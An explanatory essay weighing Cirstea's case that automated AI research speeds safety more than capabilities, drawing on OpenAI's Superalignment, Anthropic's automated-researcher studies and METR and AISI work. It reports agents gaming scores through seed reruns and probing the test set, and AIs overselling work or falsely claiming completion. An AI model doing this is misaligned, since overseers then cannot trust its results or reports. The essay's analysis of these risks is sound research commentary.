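# Bogdan Ionut Cirstea on whether automated research helps AI safety more than capabilities

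## The question, and Cirstea's 2023 case built on OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In automated safety research, AI systems do most of the work of making AI less likely to cause serious harm, from the first idea through the experiments to the write-up. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, an independent researcher, argues that AI can speed up safety research more than it speeds up research on making AI more powerful, and that funders should pay for automated safety research at scale. He makes most of the argument in forum comments. Its fullest early statement is a project proposal from November 2023, which relies on a plan that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced that July.

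Cirstea has a PhD and postdoctoral experience in machine learning, and by late 2023 had worked on AI alignment for about a year full-time and a couple more part-time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists a £43,000 grant to Cirstea, paid in August 2022, for a year-long project on short AI timelines, meaning the possibility that very capable AI will arrive soon. Cirstea did most of the work behind the 2023 proposal while funded by the Center. The Foresight Institute's short profile, *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea*, lists the overlap between deep learning, neuroscience and alignment as a second interest.

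Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, for instance through better training methods or greater efficiency. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm. Alignment research is the part of safety research that deals with the systems' goals. Prosaic safety research consists of experiments on systems like today's rather than theory about future ones. Differential acceleration means speeding up safety research more than capabilities research.

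The order in which AI speeds up safety and capabilities research matters because a safety method helps only if it exists before the system it is meant for. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety researchers need ten more years at their present pace to learn how to build some dangerous class of system safely, and that capabilities researchers need five more years to build it. If AI assistance makes everyone ten times faster, the safety work takes one year and the dangerous system still comes first, after six months. If safety research goes four times faster and capabilities research only one and a half times faster, the safety work takes two and a half years and the system arrives after three years and four months. In general, let *S* and *C* be the years of safety and capabilities work remaining at today's pace, and *s* and *c* the speed-ups. Safety research finishes first when *s*/*c*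 is greater than *S*/*C*. The safety speed-up must therefore exceed the capabilities speed-up by enough to make up for the existing lag. The starting date also matters. In the second example, safety research finishes too late if its speed-up begins more than about thirteen months after the capabilities speed-up.

### OpenAI's plan and what became of it

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge a model's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Such methods fail once people can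 no longer tell good work from bad.

OpenAI planned to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence in stages. To train the automated researcher on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, the team would use AI systems to help with the evaluation and study how models generalize from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". According to a footnote, the solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

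The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and on 17 May Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about 25 people remained on the team by then. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had ever explained how to count the pledge. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% until a large final instalment. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet formally broken its pledge when it closed the team, though the closure made this moot. In April 2026 Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share at around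 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said publicly it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman promised tight feedback loops, rigorous testing, and more emphasis on models then in development than on theory about later ones.

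OpenAI never built an automated alignment researcher on the planned scale, so the episode did not test whether one would work. It does show that a company can call this work vital and still not supply the money and chips for it. After the team ended, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the departing OpenAI staff listed by Fortune (2024), took up the idea in a project under the fellows programme of Anthropic, a rival AI company. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against faults such as deception and flattery.

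### The November 2023 proposal

Cirstea (2023) posted the proposal, *How promising is automating alignment research?*, on the forum LessWrong on 28 November 2023, while Superalignment was still running. The aim was to recruit collaborators through AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams around research projects. Cirstea planned a literature review, with no experiments, to investigate whether automation was promising. Cirstea wrote that a negative finding would be valuable too, but gave a specific argument for expecting a positive one.

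The argument begins with the claim that systems like the large language models of 2023 are relatively easy to align, "even if non-robustly". If automated research comes soon, the systems that carry it out will probably resemble current ones, so what researchers have learned about current systems will still apply. The word "relatively" matters because, according to *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay on the same strategy, the plan's success depends on the automated researcher being easier to align than artificial general intelligence. The essay also describes a chicken-and-egg problem, since the builders need some alignment solution before they can safely build the machine meant to find one. It suggests starting with a modest solution, then improving the system and its alignment in turns.

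Cirstea next argues that many firms want their current models to be helpful so they can sell them, so the market will pay for part of the alignment that an automated researcher needs. Plans that aim straight at superintelligence get no such funding, because nobody yet sells it or knows what it will look like. This argument is reasonable for helpfulness but weaker for the qualities that matter most in a researcher whose results are hard to check. Customers are much less likely to notice an assistant that leans towards results its user hopes to see than a chatbot that refuses simple requests. The history of Superalignment also suggests that a firm's willingness to pay may not extend to the research itself.

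A successful automated researcher can also be copied, and Cirstea expected the copies to supply the equivalent of "millions of person-years of alignment research" within a couple of months, more than unaided humans had ever done. Under the proposal, people could then, in principle, delegate the whole problem of aligning superintelligence to these systems, though critics dispute this step, as discussed later. Cirstea attached two conditions. Aligning roughly human-level systems has to be fairly easy, and at least a few months must pass between the arrival of fully automated alignment researchers and the point at which catastrophe becomes a serious possibility. Cirstea thought that progress in AI governance, including the measures that came out of that autumn's AI safety summit, improved the odds of getting those months.

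The proposal does not say which kind of research automation will reach first. It only lists "When should we expect automated alignment research vs. automated capabilities research?" as a question for the future team. This is a large gap, because both jobs involve writing code, running experiments on models and reading the results, and a system able to do one may well be able to do the other in the same month. A company with millions of copies could set them all to capabilities research. The 2023 argument therefore addressed how much safety research could come from automation, but gave little reason to expect automation to speed up safety research more than capabilities research. Cirstea has since tried to supply that reason, claiming that automated safety research is already ahead.

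### Millions of person-years

The number of copies needed to meet the quantity claim is the number of person-years wanted, divided by the product of the period in years and each copy's speed relative to a human. If "millions" means two million, its lowest value, and "a couple of months" means two, or one sixth of a year, the claim requires 12 million copies at human speed or 1.2 million at ten times human speed. These figures assume that a copy works human hours. If a person-year is 2,000 hours of work and the copies never stop, about 2.7 million are enough at human speed.

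The argument does not need numbers this large. The Superalignment team had about 25 people for ten months, which is roughly 20 person-years of work. If Cirstea's figure were a thousand times smaller, at 12,000 copies running at human speed, two months would still yield a hundred times the total hours that team worked. Cirstea continues to rely on this contrast. In an undated comment, Cirstea describes the future workforce of AI safety researchers as "much more numerous and cheaper to run" and proposes leaving most of the remaining work on superintelligence to it.

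Research takes more than hours of work, because some steps have to follow one another. If a line of work needs ten experiments, each designed in light of the one before and each requiring a week of training, it takes ten weeks, which is longer than the two months allowed. Adding copies or thinking faster would not shorten this sequence of training runs. Amdahl's law describes the general limit. If 5% of a job has to run in sequence at the old speed, no number of parallel workers can make the whole job more than twenty times faster. Copies could still follow many lines of work at once, which would help a great deal with a problem that splits into independent parts. It is unclear how far the alignment of superintelligence splits in this way.

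The copies also need chips, both to run on and for experiments. Kahn's sources said that a shortage of computing power held back the more ambitious ideas of the Superalignment team, which had 25 people. If the workforce grows a thousandfold and the computing power for experiments stays the same, each researcher's share falls to a thousandth of what it was. Cirstea later replied that much safety research needs only small experiments, which would ease this constraint without removing it.

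Checking may be the tightest limit. If one hour of expert attention is enough for every hundred hours of automated work, two million person-years of research would need 20,000 person-years of checking. Finishing that in the same two months would take 120,000 qualified people, and no such workforce exists. OpenAI planned to have AI systems help with evaluation, and Cirstea has also mentioned automated reviewing, so the saving in human labour depends on how far people can trust the AI reviewers.

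Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, raised a different doubt about multiplying copies. Samin argues that no number of copies of a system below human level will solve a problem that demands a lot of the best human thinking, while many copies of a human-level system may together amount to a superhuman one, able to solve alignment quickly but also to kill everyone. Samin concedes that this threshold is fuzzy and omits some nuance. The argument also treats all the copies as a single agent, but a million copies working on separate problems with little contact would be less dangerous than a million acting together. Still, Samin's objection applies to the person-years figure, which counts all hours as interchangeable even though a thousand hours of mediocre work may not produce the one good idea a project needs.

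### The Metaculus forecast

The proposal cites forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions of future events, to show how valuable successful automation would be. Cirstea reported that on 10 November 2023 the site's forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10%, falling to 3% if OpenAI announced by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. Cirstea wrote that these forecasts, taken at face value, made automating alignment research "probably easily one of the most impactful projects" for reducing existential risk.

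The inference is invalid. Metaculus' *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027?* estimates the probability of human extinction by 2100 in futures where OpenAI makes the announcement, and those futures may differ from the rest in many other ways. For example, say alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the risk of extinction is 3% if it is easy and 17% if it is hard, so the overall risk is 10%. Say also that OpenAI would make its announcement in one in fifty easy worlds and in no hard ones, and that neither the announcement nor the work behind it would affect anyone's survival. Forecasters who knew all this would still put the risk at 3% rather than 10% if the announcement happened, because it would mean that alignment was easy. Some of the real forecasters' seven-point difference may reflect the benefit of solving alignment, but the forecast cannot show how much.

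The condition also doesn't require automation. OpenAI could find a solution through human work alone, or announce one that turns out to be wrong, and another company could succeed while OpenAI announced nothing. The announcement is also now unlikely. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* stood at 1% in June 2026, with 218 forecasters. Even if the announcement caused the whole seven-point drop, a 1% chance of it would lower the expected risk by only 0.07 percentage points. The 1% forecast is weak evidence about automation in general, because OpenAI had closed the team two years earlier. It also doesn't measure how much a new project would raise the chance of success, which the project's value depends on.

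The starting figure of 10% is also uncertain. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 2%, as was the forecast for a related question on whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Neither forecast covers extinction from any cause by 2100, so they do not refute the 10%, but if the risk that alignment could remove is nearer to 2%, a seven-point reduction is impossible. Extinction forecasts are also hard to hold to account, because nobody would be left to score a forecaster who wrongly bet on survival. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, Cirstea acknowledged that Metaculus forecasts can be inconsistent with one another and said that nobody should rely on them alone.

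## Cheap experiments: the argument that safety research gains more

Cirstea expects safety research to gain more because of published results and cost. In a comment citing a 2026 study, Cirstea writes that published results are already stronger for automated safety research than for automated capabilities research. Cirstea thinks one reason is that many kinds of prosaic safety research "tend to require a lot less compute", so automated researchers can make more attempts on the same budget. For example, $18,000 covers 18,000 experiments at $1 each but only 18 at $1,000 each. Much safety research already uses small models, especially outside the largest companies.

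Some useful experiments cost about a dollar. In an exchange collected in *All of Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's Comments + Replies*, the interpretability researcher Adam Karvonen gave that price for training sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a language model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. When Cirstea asked what a $1 run included, Karvonen described training six autoencoders on 200 million tokens (word fragments) processed by Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Karvonen thought this was enough to test new autoencoder designs, and that AI agents could therefore afford to try many.

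A cheap experiment still has to produce a clear result. The comment Karvonen was answering quotes a finding that no autoencoder design is best for every purpose, and that a single overall score would hide the trade-offs. Capabilities researchers can also run cheap experiments, such as changing the software around a model or speeding up the training of a small one. In an earlier comment, Cirstea called tests of automated machine learning research "a very decent proxy" for when AI could automate much of prosaic safety research. If so, both kinds of research should become automatable at about the same time, and any advantage for safety would have to come from cheaper or more productive experiments.

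### Anthropic's two studies

Cirstea's two examples of strong safety results are the automated discovery of attacks on language models and an Anthropic study of weak-to-strong supervision. In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model is trained using only the judgements of a weaker one. Researchers use it as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The study scored each method by performance gap recovered (PGR):

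PGR = (method's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared code and findings through a common forum. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the chance that the weak teacher is wrong about each example and combines that estimate with the strong model's own guess to correct the labels. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses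 the student's predictions to correct them again.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the human researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, unlimited scoring let the agents use the test data to choose a method, so it was no longer an independent check. Agents also exploited the scoring system in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They reran training with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result, and they recovered correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

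Tests on new data are therefore more informative. The agents' best idea also worked on judging answers to maths and coding problems. A second idea, which relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, worked on maths but failed on coding, where those guesses were much weaker. Small models made the search cheap, but the one attempt to use its results at full scale produced no clear gain. The team tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they did not draw out the model's preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

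A follow-up study did better on larger models. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it is processing. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, the agents trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, then received a score based on several benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

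For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated its score. The check for lost ability was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five, though each drop was within the margin of error.

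Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the improvement would hold elsewhere. The result is still good evidence that automated safety research can work on a large model when a score is available.

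### What extra attempts are worth

The value of making many attempts depends on how well the score identifies the best one. Suppose the true value of research ideas follows a normal distribution. The best of 10 ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above. A thousand times as many attempts therefore yields 2.5 times the gain, provided researchers can tell which idea is best.

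Now suppose they must choose by a benchmark score that correlates at only 0.4 with real safety. The expected value of their choice is the correlation multiplied by the expected top score. For 10,000 ideas this is 0.4 × 3.85, or 1.54. A capabilities team with a perfect measure would get the same result from only 10 ideas. The extra attempts still help the safety team, because choosing from 10 ideas by the same benchmark would yield only 0.62. At a correlation of 0.8, the safety team's result would be 3.08, twice the capabilities team's.

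The correlation of 0.4 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The real correlation could fall as the search grows, because agents that look for higher scores also find flaws in the scoring. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. These agents made little effort to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that more determined ones could manipulate the evaluations.

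### A forecast that puts capabilities first

One forecast compares the two kinds of research more systematically and reaches the opposite conclusion to Cirstea's. Its author asked which areas AI would speed up tenfold first, and scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that are easier to speed up. The scores combine the author's judgement with ratings from three AI models. The weighted averages were 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety.

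The table below regroups the forecast's figures by factor. The last column shows each factor's share of the 1.24-point difference, which is negative where the factor favours safety.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Share of the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | 1.18 |
| Low need for compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | 0.38 |
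| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | 0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | 0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | 0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | 0.08 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** | **1.24** |

In the forecast, safety research needs less compute, as Cirstea argues, but its poorer feedback more than cancels this advantage. Safety scores higher than capabilities only if the weight on compute rises from 2.5 to about 5.4. If feedback quality is left out, the two nearly tie, at 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. Alignment theory scores lowest of the ten areas and falls outside Cirstea's claim, which is about prosaic research, but excluding it raises the safety average only to 5.50.

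However, Anthropic's agents were working on problems that already had a numerical score. If the four remaining safety areas had feedback as good as the capabilities average, they would reach 6.53, slightly ahead of capabilities. On the forecast's figures, Cirstea could therefore be right about safety problems with good benchmarks but wrong about safety research as a whole. The share of safety research that has good benchmarks matters more than the difference in compute.

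These figures are imprecise. The author spent about a week on the forecast, warned that its conclusions depend on uncertain weights, and left out how easily work splits into parallel parts. Leaving that out may understate how much safety research gains, since a large automated workforce would exploit cheap experiments by working in parallel.

One commenter replied that the forecast underrated another advantage of safety research. Once models can do tasks that last weeks, testing whether a new one is more capable may also take weeks, while many safety experiments could still use short tasks. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

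Lermen, in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, also expects AI to accelerate capabilities research first, because that work is easier to specify and verify. Lermen notes that human researchers have made rapid progress on capabilities but much less on understanding models' internals or eliminating prompt injection. AI already helps with chip design, faster matrix multiplication and the production of training data, all of which have fairly clear measures of success. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did reduce prompt injection on benchmarks, which weakens Lermen's example, though this is far from eliminating it. Someone replying to Lermen accepted that theoretical work would be harder to automate but still expected AI to accelerate prosaic alignment research. They added that if capabilities would otherwise come first, that was a reason to start automating alignment sooner.

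### Capabilities research in late 2026

Cirstea's comparison covers only published results, and AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret. Cirstea has also quoted a statement in a video that "GPT-5.6-Sol autonomously post-trained GPT-5.6-Luna", which is a capabilities example. Both are OpenAI models, and post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The quotation comes without the speaker's name or any cost, score or account of human help, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's detailed studies. If the statement is accurate, this is the same kind of achievement as Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8.

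Stronger evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities and had unusually deep access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its own safety policy, although Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently.

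METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As a result, outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The redactions also weaken Cirstea's comparison, because capabilities results can look sparser in public when companies withhold them.

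If the estimate is right, safety research at Anthropic would have to more than double its speed to speed up more than capabilities research has. There is no equivalent estimate for safety. Some of the acceleration probably helps both. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents alone have plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, based on the company's report that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Safety researchers also write code, so this gain need not favour capabilities.

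OpenAI's data on pretraining loss are also evidence of rapid progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record and proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and roughly seven times faster since February 2026, at a rate of 0.156 a year.

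Automated research may not be the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and caught up on computing power. This would produce the same sharp bend in the curve without any research done by AI. Until OpenAI releases more detail, the loss record is better evidence that capabilities are advancing quickly than that AI is doing the research.

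However, capabilities researchers have an advantage because safety researchers have no measure as general as loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and behave well, but it quickly gives pretraining researchers a number that tracks much of what they want.

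They may also have to build new measures largely by hand. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. METR tested AI models on this skill in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, even as models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers. For now, agents can quickly search for methods that raise a safety score, but they still need people to design useful evaluations.

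### Measuring the two accelerations

Better data could settle some of this disagreement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics and recommends three for comparing safety with capabilities. AI companies could test models on research tasks from both fields and see in which field they improve faster. They could run randomized trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. They could also regularly survey staff about how much AI helps them, then compare the safety teams with, for instance, the pretraining teams.

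Surveys are the easiest of these to run, but researchers may misjudge their own productivity. Trials are more objective but much more expensive, because they need skilled participants. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so Chan and colleagues call for tests of safety work such as interpretability and the search for harmful behaviour. They also suspect that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if models hide misbehaviour. The difficulty of measuring safety also affects the metrics, since a safety team could complete its research tasks ten times faster without making AI systems ten times safer.

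## Handing the harder problems to AI researchers

Some of the work that superintelligence requires, such as deciding whether a whole argument for a system's safety holds, has no benchmark. Cirstea's plan, as in 2023, is to first build trustworthy AIs that can do safety research at a roughly human level, then leave most of this work to them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a simple argument for this order. An AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher. But they might be able to build only the researcher unaided and need its help to build the superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that people could use such a researcher without handing everything over to it, since they could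 keep checking its work and step in when they find a problem.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to a pessimistic book on superintelligence, proposes that each generation of AI align a slightly more capable successor, so that no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself. Agents that people trust with 12-month research tasks might build agents that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, for example by having many of the older agents grade each newer one.

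### Characters learned from text

Cirstea thinks the first step is feasible because the training data already includes the characters of human safety researchers. Language models learn to predict text by many kinds of people, including scientists, and later training can bring out one of these characters, or personas. There is no comparable record of a benevolent superintelligence, which is a reason to aim for human-level AI.

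There is some evidence that models pick up broad dispositions this way. According to the same essay, models trained to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, also do so in programming and in other languages. The essay's explanation is that the models already had the concept of following instructions. They may also have the concept of an honest researcher.

However, an honest researcher can still be wrong. In a forum comment, Wei Dai distinguishes AIs that don't try hard to solve alignment from AIs that try but make innocent mistakes. Dai suspects the mistakes could be more dangerous, because people already notice poor effort on easy tasks. The argument from personas is mostly about effort and intentions. It gives less reason to expect good judgement on new problems, particularly in alignment, a young field with few experts to imitate and few examples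 of excellent work.

Carlsmith considers the extreme case of an AI that learns to imitate one top researcher, "Bob", from everything Bob has produced. This would be a quick way to get an automated researcher if the AI kept behaving like Bob on problems where nobody could check its answers. Carlsmith says it is a very open question whether it would, though one that experiments could help answer. Bob's papers also record conclusions better than the thinking behind them, and even a perfect copy would have Bob's blind spots.

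Current AIs already fail to behave like careful scientists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Jeremy Gillen used to think that language models could do useful research safely because they had no goals of their own. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen now argues that research ability requires some goal-directedness, since a researcher has to get past obstacles that nobody foresaw. If so, the good behaviour of today's models may not carry over to models with that ability. Anthropic's agents have already done research on scored problems, so this objection matters most for longer and more open-ended projects.

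Cirstea has suggested a test of how human-like a model is that doesn't rely on the model's words, and calls it "somewhat wild". Researchers would compare the model's internal activity with recordings of human brains processing the same inputs, and treat a sharp drop in the correlation as a warning that the model had begun to represent language in a non-human way. A high correlation would not show that the model is a good judge of research.

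### From scored problems to unscored ones

Cirstea names four kinds of automated work that could lead from problems that are easy to score to ones that are hard to evaluate: weak-to-strong research, formalised mathematics, parts of whole brain emulation and automated reviewing.

Weak-to-strong research could supply ways to train a capable model from flawed human judgements. But the score that guided Anthropic's agents required correct labels, which nobody has for a task that people cannot judge. Carlsmith suggests training a model on the easiest problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and extrapolating from the results to predict how it will do on problems they cannot check. In its follow-up study, Anthropic deliberately chose faults that have public benchmarks and contrasted them with hard-to-supervise tasks such as eliciting what a model knows but does not report.

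With formalised mathematics, an AI writes a proof in a language that a computer can check line by line. This removes almost all the human labour from checking the proof, but people must still decide whether the theorem means what they intend. Suppose an AI proves that a system never sends a message without permission, but the theorem defines permission as a setting that the system itself can change. The proof is correct but useless, because the system can give itself permission. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers turning a vague concern into an exact statement a main bottleneck in alignment research. Writing in March 2026, Africa thought AI could help to brainstorm formal statements but could not yet judge whether one captured the right concern, and did not expect that to change within 18 months.

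Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. AI could automate some of the scientific and engineering work involved. Carlsmith sees the appeal of fast, copyable researchers who have human values by default, but expects most versions of the plan to also need a significant slowdown in AI development. Someone would have to establish that the copy thinks as the original did, and neuroscientists have much poorer experimental access to brains than AI researchers have to models. Emulated people would still disagree about which alignment research is good, as living researchers do.

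### Automated reviewing and the cost of checking

Automated reviewing matters because human checking limits how much AI researchers can speed up research. Suppose a project normally takes 300 days of skilled labour, and people need 100 days to check an AI's version of it. Even if the AI finishes instantly, the same staff can complete such projects at most three times as fast. In general, if checking takes a fraction *v* of the original research labour and only people can do it, the speed-up is at most 1/*v*.

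One commenter on *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* guessed that automation was unlikely to speed up alignment research more than threefold, which implies a *v* of one third. The commenter often found that language models slowed down work on proofs because their mistakes were so hard to spot. People would also have to spend time judging research to train the AI. A tenfold speed-up, the figure Cirstea has in mind, needs a *v* of one tenth or less. Even that is not enough if much of the work is bad. If checking each result takes a tenth of the original labour but only one result in three is sound, people spend three tenths of the original labour for every sound result, and the speed-up is limited to 3.3 times.

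AI reviewers could raise the limit. If they take over a share *a* of the checking, the limit becomes 1/(*v*(1 − *a*)). If *v* is one third, they would have to do 70% of the checking to allow a tenfold speed-up and 97% to allow a hundredfold one. Another commenter on Lermen's post expected tools to make human checking much faster too, for example probes that read a model's internal activity for signs that it is making something up.

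The new danger is that the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the researcher. Suppose 100 results each contain a serious flaw, and each reviewer catches 90% of flaws. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would together miss about one. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same flaws, ten get through, and the second approval only makes people more confident in those flawed results.

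Experiments by the researcher Jacob Pfau suggest that this matters in practice. Pfau had AI critics attack a proposed solution before a judge scored it, and asked why extra critics help. Most of the benefit came from averaging over more critics. Using the same effort to find the strongest criticism added little, except in one set-up on a coding benchmark. Averaging cancels out random errors but does not remove errors that all the critics share.

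### A wrong safety assessment without sabotage

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a detailed warning about such errors, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) assume that the AI researchers are not scheming, meaning that they do not strategically pursue a hidden objective. They also set aside cases where the research fails and everyone knows it. They worry that people could deploy a dangerous system because honest research had convinced them it was safe.

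In their model of the plan, one generation of agents works with people to align the next. The work ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy that generation, which then helps assess its successor. Small risks add up over successive generations. If each assessment is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%.

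Making an assessment involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, though people may still judge it well, just as almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. One such task is predicting how an advanced system will behave from safer experiments. Researchers cannot test the system in situations where it could do serious harm, so they test its honesty in artificial settings or experiment on weaker models, then judge how far the results carry over.

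Another is to combine many uncertain results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, and that all assume personas explain how agents behave. That assumption is close to the one behind Cirstea's own argument. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper would certainly clear a safe agent but would also clear a scheming one half the time. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the chance of scheming is now about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would have cleared any agent, the true figure is about 17%. That is more than a hundred times higher, even if no individual paper contains a mistake. A hundred more papers of the same kind would barely change it.

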